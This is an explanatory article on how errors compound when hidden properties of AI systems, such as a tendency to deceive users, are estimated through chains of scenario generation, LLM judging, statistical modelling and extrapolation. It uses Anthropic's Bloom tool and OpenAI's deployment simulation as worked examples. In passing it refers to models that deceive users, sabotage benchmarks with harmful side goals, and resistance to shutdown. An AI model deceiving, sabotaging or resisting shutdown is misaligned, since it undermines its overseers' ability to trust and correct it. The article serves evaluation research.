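# How errors compound when hidden properties of AI systems are estimated in stages

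## Hidden properties and the chains of inference that estimate them

A hidden property of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a feature that nobody can observe directly. Examples include goals, dispositions such as a tendency to deceive users, and latent capabilities, which are things a system could do but has not yet done. Developers and regulators want to know about these properties before a system goes into use, but most of their evidence is behaviour, such as the text a language model writes, the actions it takes with software tools, and its answers to test questions.

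Goals, dispositions and capabilities cannot be observed directly, for different reasons. A disposition concerns what a model would do across a huge range of situations, most of which have never arisen, so any record of its behaviour covers only a small fraction of them. Failure on a task doesn't establish that a model lacks a latent capability, because the model may be unable to do the task or may not have tried. Goals are harder still to identify, because several different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, or disposition, which is what it tends to do.

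Social scientists have faced this difficulty for decades, since they can't measure ideology or democracy directly either. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of task, and they adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. It starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings attached to a word like "deception". Evaluators narrow this to an explicit definition, build instruments that fit the definition (annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and apply them to data to obtain measurements. In the paper's example, text that demeans social groups, the definition consists of countable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Two people can agree on the count and still disagree about whether those patterns are what "demeaning" means. The researchers add that abstract concepts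 have no directly observable, universally accepted labels against which to check the result.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give such an inference a mathematical form. Their starting point is a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between θ and b, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The evaluator sees only successes and failures, and picks the value of θ that makes them most probable. More capability always helps, but a propensity can be harmful when it is too strong or too weak. For propensities, the researchers therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely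 only when θ, which now stands for the propensity, lies within a band. Suppose that a model has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money, and that it has some bias towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to produce a wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong bias is enough. The evaluator can't observe the bias directly, but can estimate it from the pattern of mistakes over many such pairs.

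An inference is multi-stage when at least one step takes as its input something that an earlier step has inferred. Matching multiple-choice answers against a key is close to plain counting. If a second language model decides which transcripts contain deception, the count rests on those decisions, and any statement about the model's disposition rests on the count. (The errors at issue are those of the people and tools that study a model, not the mistakes that an AI agent itself accumulates while working through a long task, for which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, propose a method of their own.)

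### An invented example, and the terms it needs

In an invented example, a laboratory wants to know how often its new model deceives users in deployment, meaning ordinary use after release. The laboratory has a language model write 1,000 test scenarios and runs the new model on each. It then passes the transcripts to a judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs. The judge flags 12% of the transcripts as deceptive.

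The estimand is the exact quantity the laboratory wants to estimate, here the share of real conversations in which the model deceives the user. A complete statement would also specify the period, the users and what counts as deception. The judge's flag is a proxy, something observable that serves as evidence for the hidden property.

The same data can be used to estimate different quantities, or estimands. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows this for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, one set of scores can be used to estimate accuracy on exactly those questions or on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the wider universe is larger, and two models may differ significantly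 on the fixed set but not on the universe. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls it "target substitution" when an analyst answers an easier question than the one asked without saying so. Reporting the invented 12% as "the rate of deception in deployment" would be an example.

An estimand should also specify what is averaged over. *Measured or Real?* (2026) distinguishes the unit, such as one test item, from the replicate, which is one instance of the randomness that the evaluator averages over. It defines a unit's target value as its mean over replicates. The laboratory's unit is a scenario. Its replicates could be only reruns of the same prompt or could also include rewordings, and the 12% refers to a different quantity in each case.

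An estimate can differ from its estimand because of random error or bias. Random error varies from one repetition of a study to the next and tends to average out. Bias stays the same across repetitions. For example, a judge that misclassifies polite vagueness as deception will keep doing so however many transcripts it grades. The standard error is the typical size of the random error. For a share p from n independent trials, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the laboratory's estimate has a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000), or about 1.03 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 10.0% to 14.0% from sampling error alone. Using four times as many scenarios would halve the interval's width but would not change any bias.

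Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. A method for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage, and one can test this by choosing a true value, simulating many data sets from it, and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package whose developers chose its default methods based on such tests. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Coverage can get worse with more data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations in which the choice of prompt and judge added an error that the usual interval ignores. As the number of items grew, the interval narrowed around an inaccurate estimate and contained the true value less and less often.

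When no event occurs, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, so this case needs its own rule. If each of n independent trials produces the event with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the judge had flagged nothing in 1,000 transcripts, for example, a flag rate of 0.3% would still be plausible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule for problems that a language model does not solve in any of 128 attempts, where the bound is 2.3%. The paper treats correct answers to such problems as effectively zero-probability events, which seems generous because a success rate of 2.3% would mean about 23 successes in 1,000 attempts.

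Two rates measure a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. A judge that flags 45 of 50 deceptive transcripts and clears 80 of 100 honest ones has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, here 0.70. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that provides no information because it flags deceptive and honest transcripts at the same rate. With a J of 0.70, a 10-point rise in the true rate of deception raises the flagged rate by only 7 points. Evaluators can correct for this distortion if they know both the sensitivity and the specificity.

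### Writing the chain down

A short diagram can show the laboratory's inference. The items between the arrows are what the laboratory has, and the label beside each arrow gives the estimand, the quantity that step's output should estimate.

```
Scenarios that the generator could write
   |
   |  SAMPLING: share of conversations in which the
   |  model deceives the user, over all such scenarios
   v
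1,000 transcripts
   |
   |  LABELLING: share of these 1,000 transcripts in
   |  which the model deceives the user
   v
Flags on 12% of the transcripts
   |
   |  STATISTICAL MODELLING: share that this judge
   |  would flag, over all such scenarios
   v
12%, with an interval of 10.0% to 14.0%
   |
   |  EXTRAPOLATION: share of real conversations in
   |  which the model deceives the user
   v
A rate for deployment
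   |
   |  INTERPRETATION: strength of the model's
   |  disposition to deceive
   v
A claim about the model
```

The exercise is useful because comparing the wording from arrow to arrow exposes the assumptions. "Would flag" has to become "deceives", and "all such scenarios" has to become "real conversations". Each change is an assumption that somebody has to defend. The interval of 10.0% to 14.0% covers only the uncertainty in the statistical modelling arrow. If the judge were poor or the scenarios untypical, the rate in deployment could be 2% or 25%, and the interval would be the same.

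### Five kinds of stage

The labels in the diagram refer to kinds of stages that recur in most evaluations of hidden properties. These stages differ in whether more data would help and whether anyone can ever check the answer.

| Stage | Does more data reduce its error? | Does ground truth exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random part, yes; a wrong mix of cases, no | Partly, in records of real use |
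| Labelling | More transcripts, no; more trusted labels, yes | Often, from careful human labelling |
| Statistical modelling | Yes, if the form of the model is right | In simulations; seldom in the real data |
| Extrapolation | Only data from the new setting | Yes, but it arrives late |
| Interpretation | Hardly | Rarely, outside models with planted properties |

Sampling covers everything that decides which situations the model meets. The usual worry is that generated scenarios look artificial. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports realism ratings from 100 people, with five raters for each scenario. Such ratings are a worthwhile check on single scenarios, but a set of realistic scenarios can still contain far too many tempting situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, which makes the average over the set wrong for that use.

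In labelling, the number of trusted labels matters more than the number of transcripts. Judging another 10,000 transcripts takes little effort but repeats the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about rates corrected for the judge's errors. Once the judged transcripts are practically unlimited, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the finite calibration set, the cases with trusted labels that evaluators use to measure the judge's error rates. Human labels are themselves only a good approximation to the truth, and a weaker one for deception, because a transcript may not settle whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake.

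Statistical modelling turns labels into an estimate with an interval. Even the simple formula behind the laboratory's interval is a model, and it assumes that the 1,000 results are independent. Simulation can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for the data at hand. If the 1,000 scenarios are really variations on 50 ideas, the results are not independent, and adding more variations on those ideas will not make them so.

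Extrapolation is the stage where evaluators most often have to wait to learn whether they were right, and few evaluations check it at all. OpenAI has shown one way to do so. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers estimated, before release, how often a model would misbehave in production by replaying earlier user conversations with the new model in place of the old one. According to The Decoder, the work drew on about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could look at real usage. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. When the frequency of a category shifted significantly between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the shift 92% of the time. Predicting the direction is a weaker test than predicting the rate. And if the same sort of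 classifier labels both the simulated and the real conversations, the comparison tests the extrapolation from simulation to real use but not the accuracy of the labels.

Interpretation is the step from a rate of behaviour to a claim about what the model is like or what it aims at. If two accounts of a model predict the same transcripts, collecting more transcripts of that kind will not show which one is correct.

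### Bloom, an automated chain

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that automates most of such a chain. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps. In the first, Understanding, an AI agent reads a researcher's description of a behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what to measure. Ideation then produces scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour. In Rollout, an agent converses with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tool responses, until the conversation reaches its maximum length or the behaviour appears. In Judgment, a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a further model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set. The main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

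Bloom's Understanding stage narrows a concept to a definition, as in Wallach and colleagues' framework, except that a language model does part of it. Ideation and Rollout together make up the sampling. Judgment is labelling, the elicitation rate with its spread over repeated runs is very simple statistical modelling, and the meta-judge's report is interpretation. Bloom has no stage for extrapolation, so anyone who quotes an elicitation rate as a deployment rate is adding that inference themselves. The figure is probably too high for deployment, because the scenarios are designed to elicit the behaviour and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence of a behaviour in the models they test is generally unknown.

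The estimand of an elicitation rate therefore includes the configuration file, which Anthropic asks users to cite with every figure, and the models that fill each role. For one planted trait, cheerfulness that increases over the conversation, models with and without the trait scored about six points apart under most rollout agents but about one point apart when GPT-5 played that role. Figures with the same name can also have different estimands. Bloom's sabotage benchmark instructs the model to pursue a harmful side goal, so the rate reflects whether the model can and will do so when told. The self-preservation benchmark measures whether a model resists shutdown.

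In the benchmark results that Anthropic published with Bloom, Claude Opus 4.5 has an elicitation rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions), based on three sets of 100 transcripts. If none of the 300 reached a score of 7, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate, provided that the transcripts are independent trials. They may well not be, because they come from one agent and one configuration file. Bloom's diversity setting can also make scenarios less independent, since at a value of 0.2 a set of 50 consists of ten ideas and four variations on each.

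Gupta and colleagues checked the judge against human labels by hand-labelling 40 transcripts, covering 12 behaviours, and having 11 language models score the same transcripts. They compared the scores by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B only 0.23. The developers had refined the judge's instructions using the failures of the two leading models, and they concede that this probably explains part of the lead. Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels at the top and bottom of the scale, and the developers found no systematic error in the few cases of stark disagreement.

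This is a better check than many judges get, but interpreting an elicitation rate requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold of 7, for the behaviour in question. A rank correlation measures only how well the judge orders the transcripts. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would keep a nearly perfect correlation, yet every transcript that humans scored 6 would reach the threshold. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, which leaves three or four for each. Pooling them would not help much. If 20 of the 40 were true cases and the judge caught 18, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 70% to 97%.

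## Working out how errors combine along a chain

An error at one step of the laboratory's chain may change the final figure a lot or hardly at all, depending on how strongly the figure responds to that step and whether errors at other steps push in the same direction. For numerical quantities such as rates and counts, scientists and engineers calculate the combined effect with the law of propagation of uncertainty. The usual reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Stages that output a verdict, such as a judge's flag, need a different rule, but the result still depends on whether the errors are related.

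### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Suppose that an evaluator calculates a figure z from two inputs, x and y. If x is off by a small amount δx, then z is off by about c·δx, where c is the slope of z with respect to x: the change in z per unit change in x while y stays fixed. An error δy in y contributes d·δy in the same way, where d is the slope with respect to y. Adding the two gives

δz ≈ c·δx + d·δy.

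Squaring both sides gives

δz² ≈ c²·δx² + d²·δy² + 2cd·δx·δy.

Now imagine repeating the whole study many times and averaging each term. If the errors average out to zero, the average of δx² is the square of the standard error of x, written u(x)². The average of δx·δy is the covariance of the two errors. It is positive if they tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are unrelated. The result is the law of propagation:

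u(z)² ≈ c²·u(x)² + d²·u(y)² + 2cd·cov(x, y).

With more inputs, the formula has one squared term for each input and one covariance term for each pair. Dividing the covariance by u(x)·u(y) gives the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

For a product, z = xy, the slopes are y and x. Dividing the whole formula by z² then turns every standard error into a relative one, R, expressed as a fraction of the quantity itself:

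R(z)² ≈ R(x)² + R(y)² + 2r·R(x)·R(y).

Suppose the laboratory estimates how many deceptive conversations to expect in a month by multiplying the rate of deception by the number of conversations, and each factor has a relative error of 20%. If the two errors are independent, the product has a relative error of √(0.04 + 0.04), or 28%. If they are perfectly correlated, the product's relative error is 40%. If they are perfectly anti-correlated, they cancel to first order. The errors nearly cancel if the laboratory calculated the rate by dividing a count of deceptive conversations by the same uncertain number of conversations, since overestimating that number makes the rate too low.

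"To first order" means that the formula ignores products of errors, which are small when the errors are small. These products are already noticeable when the errors are 20%. If one factor is 20% too high and the other is 20% too low, their product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its true value, which is 4% too low.

The law describes random errors. A bias keeps its sign in the first equation, and evaluators can calculate its effect only by assuming a size for it. If the laboratory's judge inflates the rate by 20% and its records inflate the number of conversations by 20%, the product is 44% too high.

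Engineers often use a shorter version of the law of propagation of uncertainty that omits the covariance term and so assumes the errors are uncorrelated. In an AI evaluation, that assumption should be justified, because the same model may write the scenarios, play the user and judge the transcripts.

### Where errors shrink and where they grow

Averaging reduces random error. The average of n results has a slope of 1/n with respect to each result, so if the results are independent and have the same standard error u, the law gives a variance of n × u²/n² = u²/n, and the standard error of the average is u/√n. Averaging over several judges helps less if they share errors, because the covariance terms do not shrink in the same way.

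Errors also shrink where a response curve is flat. In the model from educational testing, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), the slope is a·P(1 − P). With a = 1, the slope is 0.25 where the AI system succeeds half the time and about 0.05 where it succeeds 95% of the time. An error of 0.2 in the capability θ changes the predicted success rate by five percentage points in the middle of the curve but by only one point near the top.

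Evaluators mostly use the curve in the opposite direction, inferring capability from observed successes. This divides any error in the success rate by the curve's slope, so errors grow most where the curve is flat. An error of two percentage points in the success rate shifts the estimate of θ by 0.08 if the rate is near 50%, and by 0.42 if it is near 95%. Tasks that a model almost always passes are therefore a poor basis for estimating its capability, even though its results on them are easy to predict.

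Subtraction can leave a small difference with a large error. If two models have measured deception rates of 12% and 10%, each with a standard error of one point, the difference is two points, with a standard error of 1.4 if the errors are independent. A positive correlation between the errors makes the standard error smaller, because one of the slopes is negative and the covariance term therefore reduces the total. If running both models on the same scenarios produces a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to one point.

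Errors grow most when a calculation divides by a small, uncertain number. Correcting a flagged rate for the judge's errors involves dividing by the judge's J, so a weak judge magnifies every other error. The reciprocal of 0.50 ± 0.05 is 2.0 ± 0.2. For 0.10 ± 0.05 the law gives 10 ± 5, but the reciprocals of the two ends, 0.15 and 0.05, are 6.7 and 20. The law fails here because it treats the curve as a straight line over a range where the curve bends sharply. In such cases, an evaluator can carry the whole distribution of each input through the calculation. JCGM (2023) lists a separate part of its guidance on this method.

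### Yes-or-no stages in series

Suppose the laboratory now adds steps to its labelling. One model reads each transcript and writes a summary that either reports deception or does not. The judge labels the summary without seeing the transcript, and a third model reads the judge's comments and records yes or no in a database. Each step receives a yes-or-no answer, which may be wrong, and passes on its own answer.

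To see how two such stages combine, write s₁ for the first stage's sensitivity and f₁ for its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Youden's J for that stage is then s₁ − f₁. The second stage says yes with probability s₂ if it receives a yes and with probability f₂ if it receives a no. A deceptive transcript can end with a yes in two ways: both stages get it right, or the summary misses the deception and the judge raises a false alarm. Counting both ways, and doing the same for an honest transcript, gives

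P(yes | deceptive) = s₁s₂ + (1 − s₁)f₂

P(yes | honest) = f₁s₂ + (1 − f₁)f₂.

The J of the pair is the difference between these two lines, which simplifies to (s₁ − f₁)(s₂ − f₂), the product of the two stages' J values. The J of a longer chain is likewise the product of the J values of all its stages.

Johnson and Halpin derived a more general rule for the US Army in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (1974). In their model, analysts reason from reports to an enemy force's posture, from posture to indicators, and from indicators to the enemy's likely course of action. Each link is a table, or matrix, of conditional probabilities, and the whole chain is the product of these matrices. When each stage has two possible answers, J is the determinant of a link's matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the chain's J is the product of the links'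 Js. The matrix form also covers stages with more than two categories, for which a single J is not enough.

If each of the laboratory's three stages has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, each has a J of 0.8, and the chain has a J of 0.8³, or 0.512. Because the errors are symmetrical, the chain's sensitivity and specificity are both (1 + 0.512)/2, so the chain is 75.6% accurate. The chance that all three stages are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The other 2.7 points come from cases in which two stages err and the second error reverses the first.

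The loss is more serious when deception is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts (5%) are deceptive. A single stage flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 honest transcripts, so the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is 45/140, or 32%. The three-stage chain flags about 38 deceptive and 232 honest transcripts, which lowers the probability to 14%. After ten such stages it would be 6%, barely above the 5% base rate.

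The result is very different when three judges each read the transcript itself. If their errors are independent and all three flag a transcript from the same set, the probability that it is deceptive is about 97%. The reliability of a label therefore depends on which models saw the original evidence, not only on how many were involved.

Johnson and Halpin write that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This is true of J, because the chain's J is the product of the stages' J values, none of which can be above 1. The final probability can exceed that limit because it also depends on how common the property was to begin with. If 95% of transcripts were deceptive, a flagged transcript would very probably be deceptive even if the chain were weak.

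Multiplying J assumes conditional independence, which means that two stages' errors are unrelated once the true state of the case is known. For stages in series, the judge must misread a given kind of summary equally often whether the summary is right or wrong. That may not hold, because a real summary contains more than a yes or a no, and a vague one may be both more likely to be wrong and more likely to confuse the judge. If the first two stages each err 10% of the time and half the transcripts in the test set are deceptive, the pair is 82% accurate under conditional independence. Without it, the accuracy could be as low as 80%, if the judge misreads only correct summaries, or as high as 100%, if it misreads exactly the incorrect ones and so restores the right answer.

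### Chained correlations and lost information

When stages produce scores rather than verdicts, researchers often report a correlation for each link. Suppose that a judge's score correlates 0.7 with a human rating, and that the human rating correlates 0.7 with the model's real tendency to deceive. These two figures do not imply that the judge's score correlates even fairly well with that tendency.

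To see why, put all three quantities on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The judge's score is then 0.7 times the human rating plus a remainder unrelated to that rating, and the remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.49, or 0.51. The tendency to deceive splits up in the same way. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

correlation(score, tendency) = 0.49 + 0.51 × correlation(remainders).

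Under conditional independence, the remainders are unrelated, and two links of 0.7 give an overall correlation of 0.49. Otherwise the correlation between the remainders can be anything from −1 to 1, so the overall correlation can be anything from −0.02 to 1. For links r₁ and r₂, the range is r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). Two positive links guarantee a positive overall correlation only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, and for two links of 0.7 the sum is 0.98.

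Stronger correlations between stages narrow the range, though perhaps less than one would hope. The best judge in Gupta and colleagues' check of Bloom had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human labels. If those labels had a rank correlation of 0.7 with actual deception, which is only a guess, the judge's correlation with deception could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.97.

It also follows that evidence is not transitive. A can be evidence for B, and B evidence for C, while A is evidence against C. Suppose 100 of 500 transcripts contain a false statement. Thirty of those 100 are deceptive and none of the other 400 are, so a false statement raises the probability of deception from 6% to 30%. In 40 of the transcripts with a false statement, the model later corrects itself without being asked, and only one of these is deceptive. A correction makes it certain that the transcript contains a false statement,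 yet it lowers the probability of deception to 2.5%. This happens because the correction is informative about deception even for someone who already knows that the statement was false. It cannot happen when the stages are yes-or-no and conditionally independent, because the product of two positive J values is positive.

Conditional independence also limits what later stages can achieve. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty in bits. The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

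I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I stands for mutual information. No processing of Y, however clever, can increase what it reveals about X. In the example with 5% deceptive transcripts, the uncertainty about a transcript is 0.286 bits. One stage with 90% sensitivity and specificity removes 0.115 bits of it on average, and the chain of three removes only 0.039. Johnson and Halpin made the same point in words when they noted that intermediate stages reduce the data's diagnostic impact on the final hypothesis.

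Summaries can still be useful despite the inequality, because they can put information into a form that people can act on. The inequality also does not apply to a later stage that returns to the original transcripts, because that stage is no longer limited to what the summaries contain. A report written from the judge's scores alone cannot recover what the judge missed, so the laboratory has a strong reason to keep the transcripts and let whoever makes the final decision sample them.

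### How people judge cascaded inferences

Psychologists and legal scholars call a chain of this kind a cascaded inference. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin (1982) give the example of a witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. A juror has to judge how credible the witness is, and then how strongly presence at the scene points to guilt. According to Schum and Martin, many earlier studies were confused because they didn't distinguish testimony about an event from the event itself. In the same way, a judge's flag for deception by an AI system is different from the deception itself.

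Research on the subject grew quickly in the early 1970s. Schum (1973), reviewing the articles in one issue of *Organizational Behavior and Human Performance*, described a growing awareness that many important inference tasks consist of such chains. Much of the work tested whether people take short cuts. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two possible ones. People using an "as if" strategy treat a report as perfectly reliable and ignore the stage that connects it to the event. People using a "best guess" strategy, which Johnson credits to a 1972 paper by Steiger and Gettys, work from the most likely state at one stage, largely neglect the alternatives, and then adjust their answer slightly to allow for doubt. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) took up the same idea in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. A laboratory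 that passes on flagged transcripts as "the deceptive transcripts" makes a best-guess inference.

Johnson and Halpin tested the effect of chain length directly. They gave 18 enlisted soldiers a booklet of 24 problems, each about an army division of unknown type. The soldiers received information about a company, a battalion or the division itself, along with the probabilities linking companies to battalions and battalions to divisions. They then estimated the probability of each type of division. Information about a company had to pass through two intermediate stages, and information about a battalion through one. The more stages there were, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates became relative to the correct calculation. The soldiers responded to the strength of each link but underestimated how much weaker the evidence becomes when links are combined.

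Johnson's own experiment had one unreliable link and more precise odds. Each problem had two urns with mirrored contents, such as 95 red and 5 blue balls in one and the reverse in the other. An agent reported the colours of balls drawn from one of the urns. The 22 soldiers who took part knew that the agent told the truth 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. They had to pick the more likely urn and state the odds in its favour. In the main set of 1,320 answers, they picked the wrong urn only once, but their odds were often far from correct.

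When Johnson asked the soldiers how they had arrived at the odds, 20 of the 21 in the analysis said they had multiplied by the agent's reliability. This rule can be badly wrong. If an agent who is 60% reliable reports one red ball, the report has a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 if the urn is mostly red and 0.41 if it is the other urn, so the correct odds are about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the odds for a reliable report, 19 to 1, by 0.6 gives 11.4 to 1. Unreliability also weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. A 90% reliable agent reduces odds of 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but odds of 3 to 1 only to 2.3 to 1. Johnson reports that Schum, DuCharme and DePitts had found the corresponding error in experiments where people saw the data only briefly. The stronger the evidence would have been if certain, the more people overestimated it.

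However, simple overconfidence does not explain Johnson's results. Most of the soldiers' odds were too low because the soldiers inferred too little even from reliable reports. Their odds then fell too slowly as reliability dropped, and were generally too high at the lowest reliability. On average, the soldiers' odds had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct odds, and 0.80 with the odds from a rule that multiplied each soldier's own odds for a fully reliable agent by the reliability. So the soldiers discounted their best guess instead of treating it as certain, but they used the wrong rule. Both samples were small groups of soldiers working on artificial problems, and professional evaluators might do better.

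Schum and Martin studied a harder task, in which people had to combine a large body of trial evidence in their heads. Some treated contradictory testimony as corroboration, and some counted redundant testimony twice. These inconsistencies disappeared when the same people assessed the fine-grained logical steps of the same evidence. Johnson and Halpin similarly recommended that people judge the individual links and leave the combination to a computer. In their trial with intelligence officers assessing a simulated enemy, such an aid produced better estimates, but Johnson and Halpin cautioned that the comparison may have been biased because the system had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate stages.

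### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a question into stages and multiplying their probabilities has drawn a well-known objection. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives about 1.6%, and Silver's published figure was 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while the prediction-market estimate was 75%.

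Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues from this case that the method is "doomed" because people are reluctant to assign a probability such as 95% to anything uncertain. They choose figures nearer the middle, so a long enough list of stages drives the probability of any outcome towards zero. Yudkowsky allows that Silver's low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but thinks the error was probably in his figures for the last two stages, which Silver should have estimated by assuming that Trump had already won four times.

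Adding stages increases the error from a shared bias, such as a reluctance to use high figures, much faster than it increases random error. Suppose that ten probabilities each have an independent relative error of 10%. By the law of propagation, their product has a relative error of about 10% × √10, or 32%, in either direction. If a reluctance to use high figures instead makes all ten probabilities 10% too low, the errors do not offset one another, and the product is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its true value.

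In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky had singled out his work as an egregious example. jefftk had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky's main objection was that people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. jefftk answered that his figures were conditional. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics organisation would fail given that society had not collapsed. If the figures are conditional, multiplying them is correct, since P(A and B and C) equals P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

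jefftk largely agreed with Yudkowsky that conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because it is hard to imagine vividly enough that several surprising things have already happened. Someone who expected each of the first four stages to fail, and then supposes that all four succeeded, should also lose confidence in the reasoning behind their forecast for the fifth. jefftk considered this a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously. He also admitted that the first version of his estimate had included so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to 75%.

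He argues for using the method anyway because businesses use it all the time. They estimate what share of visitors will complete each step towards a purchase and multiply the shares, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison is useful, but it favours the method. A business can measure each share among the people who actually reached that step, so nobody has to imagine the earlier steps succeeding to get a conditional figure. In the laboratory's chain, labelling comes close to that situation because trusted labels are available. Interpretation usually involves nothing that can be counted, so Yudkowsky's criticism applies with more force there. Neither writer offers enough cases to establish how often the method fails in practice.

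Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that people overlook alternative routes to the same outcome. jefftk replied that his question had only one serious route, so this did not matter. Where other routes exist, the law of total probability includes them. Suppose that an evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the model deceived the user in a flagged transcript. If it did, the chance that it will deceive the user in the next similar conversation is 0.8, and if it did not, the chance is 0.1. The overall chance is

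0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59.

Multiplying along the single path gives 0.56. The gap is small here because the alternative route is unlikely. If the 0.1 were 0.5, the total would be 0.71.

Small gaps also build up over a long chain. If each further step has the same two probabilities, 0.8 after a yes and 0.1 after a no, then ten steps from the original 0.7 give a probability of 0.34, while multiplying along the single path gives 0.08. With more steps, the single-path figure approaches zero, but the true probability approaches one third. The starting value stops mattering because each step has a J of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which multiplies the starting value's influence by 0.7. The single-path product is correct only if the conclusion requires every stage to hold. Otherwise, a long chain of weak steps should move an evaluator back towards the base rate.

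## Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The laboratory's judge flagged 12% of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive. It flagged some honest transcripts by mistake and missed some deceptive ones. If the laboratory knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can use the flagged rate to estimate the true rate. It learns the error rates from a calibration set, and the estimate depends heavily on where the transcripts in that set come from.

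### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true rate of deception, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. A share θ of the transcripts is deceptive, and the judge flags a fraction q₁ of those. The other transcripts, a share of 1 − θ, are honest, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − q₀ of them. Adding the two gives the expected flagged rate:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

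Collecting the terms in θ turns this into p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, which is a straight line with a slope of J. Even if the model never deceived anyone, the judge would flag a share 1 − q₀ of the transcripts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (p + q₀ − 1)/J.

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

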